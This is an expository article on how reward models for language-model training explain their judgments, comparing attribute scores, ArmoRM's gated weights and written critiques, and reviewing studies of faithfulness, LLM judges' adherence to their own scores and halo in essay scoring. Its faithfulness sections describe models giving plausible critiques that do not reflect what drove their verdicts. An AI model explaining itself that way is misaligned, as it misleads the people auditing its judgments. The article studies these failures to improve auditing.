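# Attribute Scores and Written Critiques as Explanations of Reward Model Judgments

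## Reward models and the two kinds of explanation

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the better of two answers, as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use reward models mainly to train large language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training produces too many answers for people to grade them all by hand, so the reward model's judgments largely determine what the language model learns to write.

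Most reward models do not explain their judgments, but two designs do. One scores each answer on a fixed list of named attributes, such as correctness or clarity. The other writes an assessment in ordinary prose before reaching a decision. Both are meant to show people why one answer earned more reward than another, but they differ in how fully they do so.

### How people's choices train a reward model

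Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

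The preferences in the second step are usually choices between two answers. For example, a user might ask for a 100-word summary of a medicine leaflet. Answer A is fluent, but it is 160 words long and gets the dose wrong. Answer B is plain, 95 words long and correct. A careful labeller chooses B. In the standard setup, the dataset records the prompt, B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one, but not the labeller's reasons.

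To get from such records to a score, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r, and dividing through, gives the form that reward modeling uses:

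P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is about 0.95.

The usual way to build such a model, as Lambert describes it, is to attach a small linear layer to a language model. The layer takes the language model's internal representation at the end of the answer and outputs one number. The result is a scalar reward model, which gives a score without an explanation. The model scores both answers in each pair in the dataset, and training minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the leaflet pair, if B already scores 2 higher than A, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If A scores 2 higher, the loss is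 about 2.13, and training pushes B's score up relative to A's.

Most people who use the Bradley-Terry model know it is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, presents it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not claim that human values literally reduce to one number.

### Why a single number is hard to audit

The first difficulty comes from the subtraction in the formula. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability. The constant can even differ between prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, because training only compares answers to the same prompt. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. It could be an excellent score for a leaflet summary and a poor one for a poem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a study of social bias in reward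 models, treats the scale of the scores as arbitrary too, so its primary metrics depend only on which of two answers scores higher.

Comparing two answers to one prompt gets around this problem, but it leaves a larger one. Suppose a scalar reward model gives Answer A 1.3 and Answer B 0.4. By the formula, these scores imply about a 71 percent chance that a person prefers A. An auditor who has the leaflet can see that the model has ranked the answers the wrong way round, but she cannot tell why. The model may reward length or smooth prose, or it may be unable to match a dose in a summary against a dose in a source. Each fault needs a different repair. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that comparing scores shows which answer a reward model favours, but not which features of the answers drove the difference.

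A correct ranking would not show why the model scored B above A either. It may have detected the wrong dose, or it may just score short sentences higher. The training label recorded only that B was chosen, so any feature that correlates with being chosen can end up raising the score.

Researchers have found several such features. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give high scores to long answers whether or not they are helpful, which is a problem for a user who asked for 100 words. Length is easy to measure, but an auditor would be much less likely to think of checking for the bias reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of openly available language models, differed systematically in the values that their highest- and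 lowest-scoring responses expressed. The study traced the differences to the underlying language models, and they persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models while controlling for the source and quantity of preference data. An auditor would not discover this bias from a single score, or even from a thousand scores without a hypothesis to test.

### Attribute vectors and critiques

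One response is to replace the single number with an attribute vector, a list of scores for named attributes of an answer, with the list fixed in advance. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a well-known model of this kind, ArmoRM, to address the complaint above that reward models are black boxes and people cannot tell why one rates an answer as good. ArmoRM's attributes include honesty, verbosity and safety. Unlike in the pairwise recipe, developers train the model to predict ratings of each attribute, penalizing the squared error between the predicted and given scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A rule or small network, called the aggregator, then turns the vector into one reward.

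For the leaflet pair, a model with three attributes on a scale from 1 to 5 might output this:

| | Correctness | Instruction-following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer B | 5 | 5 | 3 |

An auditor could now dispute a specific score if, for example, the model had given Answer A a 5 for correctness. But the table still omits the dose, and He and colleagues argue that attributes chosen in advance may be too coarse to capture the specific features a reward model responds to.

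The other response is to have the model write. A critique is free text in which a model assesses one or more answers before giving a verdict, and the verdict is the final score or choice that serves as the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use the common name for such a system, a generative reward model, and contrast it with the scalar kind. Developers can train a model specially for the job or simply instruct an existing one. Lambert reproduces a widely used instruction of the second sort. It asks the model to compare two answers, to give a short explanation, to ignore their length and their order, and only then to output a letter for the winner. For the leaflet pair the critique might read:

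> Answer A reads smoothly, but it gives the wrong dose, which could harm a patient. It also runs to 160 words, although the user asked for 100. Answer B is plainer, but it states the dose correctly and stays within the limit.

The verdict that follows is B. The critique names the actual mistake, and someone holding the leaflet could check it in under a minute.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes an intermediate form, the "semi-scalar" reward model. Many of these models have two output layers, one for the critique and one for a number. When a model has both layers, readers cannot assume that the critique led to the number.

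Surveys tend to credit critiques with showing how a reward model reaches its judgments. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, calls critique-based models more interpretable than scalar ones because they expose the rationale behind each judgment. That is true if the critique gives the actual reasons for the judgment, but the model might also produce a good rationale alongside a judgment that had other causes.

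### Four standards of comparison

Auditability is how easily a person can check a judgment. It depends on how much the person must read, how much time and expertise the check takes, and whether a mistake would be noticeable. With the table above, the auditor has only six numbers to read, but she must find the wrong dose herself. The critique takes longer to read, but it cites the line of the leaflet she needs.

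Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what actually produced the verdict. Accuracy is how often the verdict agrees with a trusted label. Researchers measure accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test comparisons. A scalar reward model can be accurate without giving any explanation to audit.

Correctability is how easily a person who has found a fault can change the model's judgments in a way that holds for later answers. With an attribute vector, she might reduce the aggregator's weight on fluency. With a critique, she might rewrite the instructions, or delete a bad sentence and ask for a new verdict. Deleting the sentence only helps if it influenced the verdict, so correctability depends partly on faithfulness.

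### Faithful, sound and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and an explanation can have either one without the other. Their example is a system that makes a prediction and then uses a second component, trained on human-written explanations, to generate similar text. The output will sound reasonable, but nothing ties it to how the system reached its prediction. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

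Soundness is the degree to which the stated reasons are true of the answers and support the verdict. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that separates soundness from faithfulness: a correct argument for solving the task is independent of how the model decided. Checking soundness means comparing the explanation with the answers and the leaflet. Checking faithfulness means comparing it with the model's workings, and plausibility depends on the reader.

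The leaflet critique is sound, because every sentence in it is true and its reasons amply justify choosing Answer B. But it would be unfaithful if the model behind it picked whichever answer came second, as B did. Such a model would still have chosen B if Answer A had given the correct dose, and would have chosen A if the answers had been swapped.

Suppose another model writes, "Answer A is better because it is longer." If this model does reward length, and length decided its judgment, the critique is faithful. It is unsound, though, because being longer doesn't make a summary better when the limit was 100 words. It is also not very plausible, which helps an auditor spot the fault at once, whereas the first model's critique would give her no reason to look further.

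A real case closely resembles the leaflet pair. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100, and two answers to it. Human experts preferred the second answer, mainly because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They also noted that the second answer failed to mention playing in advance. Both models picked the second answer too. But o3-mini's explanation credited that answer with stating that its slogans were under 100 characters and with using emoji, which matched none of the experts' four points. The larger o3's explanation cited the first answer's excess length and missing product name, and it matched three of the points.

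The two models are equally accurate, but the o3-mini verdict is spuriously correct, meaning that the verdict is right but the reasons given are wrong or irrelevant. Li and colleagues explain why this happens easily in models that choose between two answers. With only two possible outcomes, a poor critique will often lead to the right one, and training that rewards only the outcome will then reinforce the poor critique. The example is less informative about faithfulness, because o3 may not have based its decision on the good reasons it listed, and o3-mini may have accurately described the emoji's role in its decision.

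Jacovi and Goldberg think an auditor cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. People who understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation would not need one, so what they rate is its plausibility. Nor is an explanation shown to be faithful when people make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. Critiques are especially exposed to this problem because language models write them, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way these models are built and trained favours plausible explanations of their own behaviour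 over faithful ones.

Even when a model computes its reward from named attribute scores, someone still has to verify that it is interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg apply this standard to any claim that a model is interpretable by design. They recall that researchers once made the same claim about attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words more than others, until later work cast doubt on it.

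The remaining way to test an explanation is to change the answers and see whether the scores change as it predicts. He and colleagues do this for scalar reward models. They take a behaviour that supposedly earned reward, add it to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. For the leaflet pair, one would correct only the dose in Answer A. If the wrong dose counted against A, its score should rise. This test is indirect, and rewriting an answer may change more than the experimenter intended. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the broader point that all measures of faithfulness are proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, since it will always be unfaithful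 on some input. They recommend asking how faithful it is, for which model and on what kind of input. For example, a reward model's critiques might be a good guide to its verdicts on doses and word counts but a poor one to its verdicts on tone.

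## How attribute scores are combined into a reward

The aggregator that turns an attribute vector into one reward usually computes a weighted sum. Developers choose the attributes, the model scores the answer on each of them, and the aggregator multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. For an answer with scores s₁ to s_K and weights w₁ to w_K, the reward is:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

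Take the leaflet pair, and suppose that a reward model scores correctness, instruction-following and clarity with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. This model misses the wrong dose in Answer A and gives both answers 3.5 for correctness. It gives A 2 for instruction-following and 4 for clarity, and it gives B 3.5 and 2. The rewards are then:

R(A) = 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.20

R(B) = 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.05

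Answer A wins by 0.15, which is the wrong result. To find out where the 0.15 came from, an auditor can work out each attribute's contribution, which is its weight times the difference between its scores for the two answers:

R(A) − R(B) = w₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + … + w_K(s_K(A) − s_K(B))

| | Correctness | Instruction-following | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| Answer A's score | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.20 |
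| Answer B's score | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.05 |
| Contribution to A's lead | 0 | −0.45 | +0.60 | +0.15 |

The contributions add up exactly to the margin, as they would for any scores when both answers have the same weights. An auditor can therefore check this last step of the calculation completely. Answer A won on clarity, which made up for what it lost by ignoring the word limit. Correctness has the largest weight but contributed nothing because the two scores are equal, so an auditor who looked only at the weights would have misread the judgment. The sum does not show why an answer with the wrong dose scored 3.5 for correctness.

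### Choosing the attributes and scoring the answers

The most direct way to get scores is to collect ratings and train a model to predict them. *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated answers, uses five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Annotators rate each attribute from 0 to 4, and the guidelines define the levels in words. For example, a helpfulness of 2 means the answer is partially helpful but misses the overall goal of the request in some way.

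People do not apply such definitions uniformly. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a second dataset with the same attributes and measured how far annotators agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after they clarified the guidelines, hired more annotators per answer and discarded about half of all the annotations. Some of that gain comes from the filtering, since they kept the ratings that agreed best. Even so, agreement on coherence reached only 0.428, compared with 0.793 for correctness, so a model learning to predict coherence has a much less reliable target.

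ArmoRM has 19 attributes, taken from ratings in eight datasets. Five come from HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated. Another five concern computer code, and one records whether an answer is safe. The other three are single quality scores from datasets that do not break quality down, so a high weight on one of them would explain little.

The merged datasets use different scales, so ArmoRM's developers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had rated them by different written standards. No dataset has ratings for all 19 attributes. An answer from HelpSteer has ratings for five, and training ignores the other 14.

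The scores come from regression heads, one for each attribute. Each head is a linear layer like the one in a scalar reward model. It multiplies the language model's internal representation of the prompt x and the answer y, written f(x, y), by its own coefficients v_k and adds up the results:

r_k(x, y) = v_k · f(x, y)

ArmoRM's developers took the language model from an existing scalar reward model and left it unchanged, so they could fit the coefficients to the ratings by ordinary linear regression on a CPU. Leaving the model unchanged also means that all 19 scores come from the same internal representation that the scalar reward model used. If a response gives a wrong dose and that representation does not encode the error, none of the scores can reflect it.

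In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) get their scores without training anything. They prompt a general-purpose language model separately for each attribute, which they call a "feature". For factuality, they ask the model whether the answer is factually correct and request a number from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"). They wrote 13 such features, including readability, specificity and bias, and added the answer's length as a fourteenth. Adding an attribute takes only a few words of new text, but it requires another call to the language model for every answer.

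Go and colleagues tested how many attributes such a model needs. They had versions with different numbers of features pick the best of 16 answers, then asked another language model, Claude 2, whether the pick was better than a random answer from the same batch. The pick won 70.7 percent of the time with helpfulness as the only feature, 75.4 percent with six features, and 74.2 percent with all fourteen. The standard errors are about three percentage points, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that splitting helpfulness into parts leads to better choices. The main argument for using more attributes is what an auditor can learn from them.

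Both of these approaches depend on people to think of the right attributes. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, automate that step as well. Their method has four stages:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compares each of 1,000 preferred answers with five others drawn at random, and proposes five features that set it apart.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar features, and the method keeps one from each group.
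3. GPT-4o marks which features are true of which answers, and the method drops any feature that applies to fewer than 5 percent of them.
4. A smaller language model tries to predict the text of the answers from the features that are true of them. Starting with an empty list, the method adds whichever feature improves the predictions most, then repeats this until it has up to 50.

GPT-4 then scores answers from 1 to 10 on each feature, much as in Go and colleagues' design, and a linear model combines the scores. With 14 features, this method was as accurate as the 14 expert-written features on a dataset of Reddit replies and about three points less accurate on a dataset of chatbot answers.

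The method selects features by how well they describe the text, without using data on which answers people preferred. Bravansky and colleagues see this as a way to avoid biases that human reward signals might introduce. But a feature can describe answers well without being a reason to reward them. On the Reddit data, the feature with the largest coefficient was "conveys surprise or unexpectedness". An auditor would probably want to know that the reward model relies on this feature, and an expert-written list would not have included it, since few developers would consider it a good quality.

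### Fixed weights and fitted weights

Developers also have to decide how much each attribute counts. The simplest option is to fix the weights for all prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues, for instance, computed their reward as:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Correctness has almost twice the weight of coherence, while complexity and verbosity have none. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. An auditor can see the exact weights, but they reflect what worked on one benchmark rather than a judgment about how much each attribute should matter.

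*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up on the same data, eliminated the weights by using helpfulness as the only attribute. It reports that this model scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one with all five attributes, at 93.0 against 92.4. A single-attribute model is simpler to train and has no attributes that could conflict, but it is a scalar reward model again, so an auditor can see only a single score.

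Go and colleagues learn the weights from people's choices instead. They first rescale each feature so that its scores average 0 and have a variance of 1, which makes the weights comparable. They then fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to about 20,000 examples from each dataset:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(w₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + … + w_K(s_K(A) − s_K(B)))

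This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward, and each term inside the brackets is a contribution. One of their examples shows how the terms work in practice. A user asks what things they can create with Java. One answer explains that Java is a programming language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other just says "Robots". Go and colleagues publish both answers' scores on five of the fourteen features, and multiplying the differences by the fitted weights gives the contributions to the first answer's lead:

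| Feature | Weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.700 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.988 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 2.259 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0 | 0 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.356 | 0.10 |

Factuality contributes the most of these five attributes. It has neither the largest weight nor the largest difference in scores, so an auditor who looked at only one of those columns would have missed it.

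Fitted weights describe what predicted people's choices given a particular set of scores, and they can change a lot when the scores come from a different model. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, helpfulness had the largest weight, at 0.246. With Flan-T5, a smaller language model, its weight was 0.037, and the top feature was whether the answer considers the user's context, at 0.420. Readability went from 0.184 to −0.120, so the reward model built on Flan-T5's scores gives a lower reward to answers that Flan-T5 scores as more readable. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, but the rank correlation between their two full lists comes to only about 0.27. One likely reason is that most of the features are positively correlated. When two features carry similar information, a regression can shift weight from one to the other without predicting much worse. An auditor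 should therefore be careful about treating a small weight as proof that people do not care about an attribute.

Because the model has only 14 weights to fit, it is less prone to learning accidental patterns in its training data. Go and colleagues tested this by treating an existing reward model as the gold standard and training other models on its preferences. Each trained model then picked the best answer from larger and larger batches. If a trained model imitates the gold standard well, its picks should score higher under both models as the batches grow. With Flan-T5 as the scorer, the rank correlation between the two models' average scores was about 0.93 on both datasets. For a scalar reward model built on the same language model, it was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. These results are encouraging, but the gold standard was another reward model, not human judgment.

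### ArmoRM's gate and its correction for length

Fixed and fitted weights both stay the same for every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* argues that this is too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe answer, but it hardly matters for a maths problem, where helpfulness should come first. Its reward model, ArmoRM, therefore computes new weights for each prompt with a gating network, or gate. Researchers still study ArmoRM, which dates from 2024. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, uses it as one of two test cases.

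The gate is a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is f(x), the language model's internal representation at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. It produces one raw number z_k for each attribute, and a function called softmax turns these into weights:

g_k(x) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₁₉))

Softmax guarantees that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1, so they are easy to read as shares. But it also means that a high score on an attribute can't lower the reward. This is a problem because most of ArmoRM's attribute scores are highly correlated with verbosity, so any mixture of them with non-negative weights would favour long answers.

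The solution is to subtract some of the verbosity score from every attribute before the gate's weights apply:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbosity

The verbosity score is the one ArmoRM learned from HelpSteer. *ORBIT* (2026), which uses the same data to steer language models, notes that HelpSteer's annotators rated verbosity on a descriptive scale from succinct to verbose, not as a mark of quality. The score can therefore serve as a measure of length. The developers set each λ_k so that the corrected score r′_k has zero correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback.

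Suppose that λ for helpfulness comes out at 0.3. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.7 and a verbosity score of 0.8 then keeps 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.46. An equally helpful answer with a verbosity score of 0.4 keeps 0.58. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores, and rearranging it shows what the correction does:

R = Σ g_k(x) r′_k = Σ g_k(x) r_k − (Σ g_k(x) λ_k) × r_verbosity

The last term effectively gives verbosity a negative weight, which the gate could not produce by itself. An audit of ArmoRM has to include this term because it does not appear in the gate's weights.

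The correction works only on average and for one dataset, so corrected scores may still rise with length on other kinds of prompts, or fall with length when a user has good reason to want a long answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) addresses the first problem. It learns how a trained reward model represents attributes such as length and confidence. For each new dataset, it identifies which attributes the rewards depend on too strongly and edits the model's output layer to reduce that dependence, without retraining the model.

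ArmoRM's developers train the gate separately from the heads. They freeze the language model and the regression heads, and train only the gate on pairs of chosen and rejected answers from ten preference datasets. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with an extra scaling factor β:

−log σ(β(R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

The scaling factor β is necessary because averaging ratings between 0 and 1, with weights that sum to 1, produces rewards that lie close together. Without β, a difference of 0.02 between two answers' rewards would imply a 50.5 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. With β at its starting value of 100, the same difference implies a chance of about 88 percent. Training adjusts β along with the gate.

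The separation also makes the scores easier to interpret. If training could adjust the heads to fit people's choices, the head labelled "correctness" might drift toward measuring whatever predicts those choices, such as a confident tone. Because the heads are frozen, the preference data can change how much the correctness score counts but not what it measures. The score may still have been a poor measure of correctness from the start.

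In ArmoRM, the contributions still add up exactly to the margin, with g_k(x) as the weight and the corrected scores in place of the raw ones. This works because the gate takes only the prompt as input, so two answers to the same prompt always get the same weights. If the gate also took the answer as input, the weights could differ between A and B, and part of the margin would come from that difference rather than from the scores.

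Contributions are useful even for models whose attributes have no names. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary preference pairs to train a reward model with 20 scoring heads and a gate, so nobody had decided in advance what each head should measure. To find out what a head measured, they gave a language model the ten answer pairs where its contribution was largest and asked for a description of the pattern. One head favoured "blunt, sardonic humor" over polite replies.

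Wang, Mu and colleagues compared this with selecting pairs by the head's weight or by its score difference. A large weight shows which prompts a head handles but not how it scores the answers, while a large score difference may come from a prompt where the head has almost no weight. On Reddit data, the head and the full model preferred the same answer in 93 percent of the pairs with the largest contributions, compared with 86 percent of pairs selected by score difference and 78 percent of pairs selected by weight. Part of this advantage is automatic, since a large contribution moves the total reward toward the answer the head favors. When the researchers removed the head, the model's choice changed in only about 8 percent of the pairs, whichever way they had selected them. A head can contribute a lot to a reward without determining which answer wins, because the other heads often favor the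 same answer.

### Predicting a distribution for each attribute

The models so far predict one value for each attribute, which may hide disagreement between raters. If half of the raters would give an answer 1 for helpfulness and the other half would give it 5, the best single prediction is 3, the same as for an answer that everyone finds mediocre. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, keeps ArmoRM's 19 attributes but uses quantile regression to predict a distribution for each. A quantile is a value below which a given share of the ratings fall, and the model predicts 19 quantiles for each attribute, from the 5 percent to the 95 percent quantile.

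Each quantile gets its own linear head, and a lopsided loss makes the head aim for the right place in the distribution. For the 5 percent quantile, predicting too high costs 19 times as much per point as predicting too low. The prediction therefore settles near the bottom of the range, where only about one rating in twenty is lower. A gate like ArmoRM's then combines the attributes quantile by quantile:

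Q(τ) = g₁(x) Q₁(τ) + … + g₁₉(x) Q₁₉(τ)

Here Q_k(τ) is the predicted quantile of attribute k at level τ. Averaging quantiles is not the same as mixing distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution. Averaging quantiles in effect assumes that an answer that does badly on one attribute does badly on all of them. The predicted spread is not purely a measure of disagreement among raters. Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same answer to future work, so some of the spread probably reflects differences between answers that the language model's representation fails to capture.

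By default, the reward is the average of the combined distribution. This is still a weighted sum of the attributes' averages, so the contributions add up as before. The distribution also allows for a more cautious reward, which penalizes a chance of very low ratings more than it credits an equal chance of very high ones. It would score the answer that splits its raters between 1 and 5 below the one that everybody rates 3. Dorka trained a language model with each kind of reward. The model trained on the cautious reward had higher values at the low end of the distribution and about the same average, but these figures came from the same reward model that was used in training. The cautious reward is harder to audit because it applies a curved function to the combined score, so the attributes' contributions no longer add up exactly to the margin between two answers.

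## What attribute scores leave unexplained

When an aggregator computes the reward from the prompt and the attribute scores alone, an answer can affect its reward only through those scores. Two answers to the same prompt with the same score on every attribute must therefore receive the same reward. If the aggregator is a weighted sum, the attributes' contributions also add up to the whole reward margin between any two answers. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every pair of answers, including untested ones.

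Breaking a margin into attribute contributions covers only the last step of the judgment. An auditor could swap the labels "correctness" and "clarity" on a model's output, and the contributions would still add up to the margin. A developer could even relabel a scalar reward model's output "quality" and give it a weight of 1. Quality would then account for 100 percent of every margin without explaining any of the judgments.

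The guarantee therefore does not explain why an answer received a particular score or establish whether the score measures what its name suggests. A regression head's output is as hard to explain as a scalar reward model's. For example, the model in the previous section gave 3.5 for correctness to a leaflet summary with the wrong dose. It may have failed to compare the dose with the leaflet, or it may have raised the score because the prose was smooth.

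### Verdicts that a judge reports beside its scores

The guarantee disappears when a model states its own overall verdict and no aggregator computes one from the scores. Developers often prompt a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, to rate two answers on several criteria and then state which is better overall. Its output looks much like ArmoRM's, with a list of named scores and a final result. But the judge writes the verdict as text, with both answers still in its input, so the verdict can depend on features that none of the scores reflect. For the leaflet pair, a judge could rate Answer B higher on every criterion and then choose Answer A.

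Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely judges' verdicts follow their own scores, which they call schematic adherence. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Their instructions listed five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared the two answers on each criterion using a five-option scale, from A being much better to B being much better, and then gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

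Feuer and colleagues next fitted a regression that predicts the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

The βs are the weights that best reproduce the judge's own verdicts, and ε is the part of each verdict that they miss. A second regression adds the square of every score and the product of every pair of scores, in case the judge combines its scores in a more complicated way than a sum. Schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two regressions, where R² is the share of the variance in the verdicts that the scores predict:

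R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the regression predicts 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The squared errors sum to 1 and the squared differences from the mean sum to 10, so R² is 0.9. If a fixed weighted sum of the attribute scores had produced the verdicts, R² would be exactly 1.

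None of the judges came close to that:

| Judge | Schematic adherence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39 to 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10 to 0.13 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores explain about three quarters of the variance in its verdicts. At the other extreme, an auditor who read DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores would learn very little about why it preferred one answer to another. Both judges that ran in two modes had higher adherence when they gave explicit reasoning. All four models are old or small by 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to current judges.

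A follow-up by Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, repeats the range from 0.10 to 0.74 and interprets low adherence as a sign that verdicts depart from the criteria in ways that no weighting of the scores could capture. That seems too strong, because the regressions fit one set of weights to all prompts, while the instructions told the judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that followed this instruction would have a lower R² than one that ignored it. ArmoRM would also have a lower R², because its gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt, even though its rewards come entirely from its scores. Badly formed output may also contribute to low adherence. Feuer and colleagues report rates of what they call score deviations of 0.06 percent for GPT-4o-mini and between 8 and 40 percent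 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup.

High adherence doesn't prove that the scores produced the verdict either. If a judge's overall impression determines all five scores and the verdict, the scores will predict the verdict very well without having produced it. Feuer and colleagues found signs of this in the correlations between scores, which were above 0.93 for most criteria. They call this factor collapse. When the scores are this closely correlated, all five give an auditor little more information than one would.

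### Halo

Halo is the tendency of a rater's overall impression to make the scores on separate attributes more alike. Correlated scores don't prove halo, because good work is often good in several ways. A student who argues clearly usually writes grammatical sentences too, and an accurate rater would give her high marks for both. To detect halo, researchers have to remove the correlation that comes from the work itself.

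Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited essay scoring by LLM judges, pre-registering the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, giving each essay a mark from 0 to 200 on each of the exam's five official competencies. A statistical model then predicted every mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual mark minus the prediction, and Sunkavalli defines a judge's halo as the average correlation between its residuals on different competencies.

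Suppose the model predicts 120 for both an essay's grammar and its argument, but the judge gives 160 for each, so both residuals are +40. One such essay is weak evidence, but if a judge's residuals regularly rise and fall together, a general impression of each essay is probably affecting all of the judge's marks.

The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges. The correlations between residuals were lower, from 0.15 to 0.49 with an average of 0.26, so the essays seem to account for much of the raw correlation.

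Sunkavalli had planned to compare these figures with the halo of trained human raters on two sets of English essays from ASAP, a public essay corpus. The human figures were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by slightly more than the pre-registered margin of 0.10. The comparison also had a serious weakness, because the judges and the human raters marked different essays in different languages, using different criteria.

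Sunkavalli therefore ran a second comparison. Eleven of the judges marked the same English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and a single statistical model for each set produced everyone's halo figures:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

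On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either human rater. On set 8, two judges showed more halo than the less halo-prone rater, but none showed more than the other.

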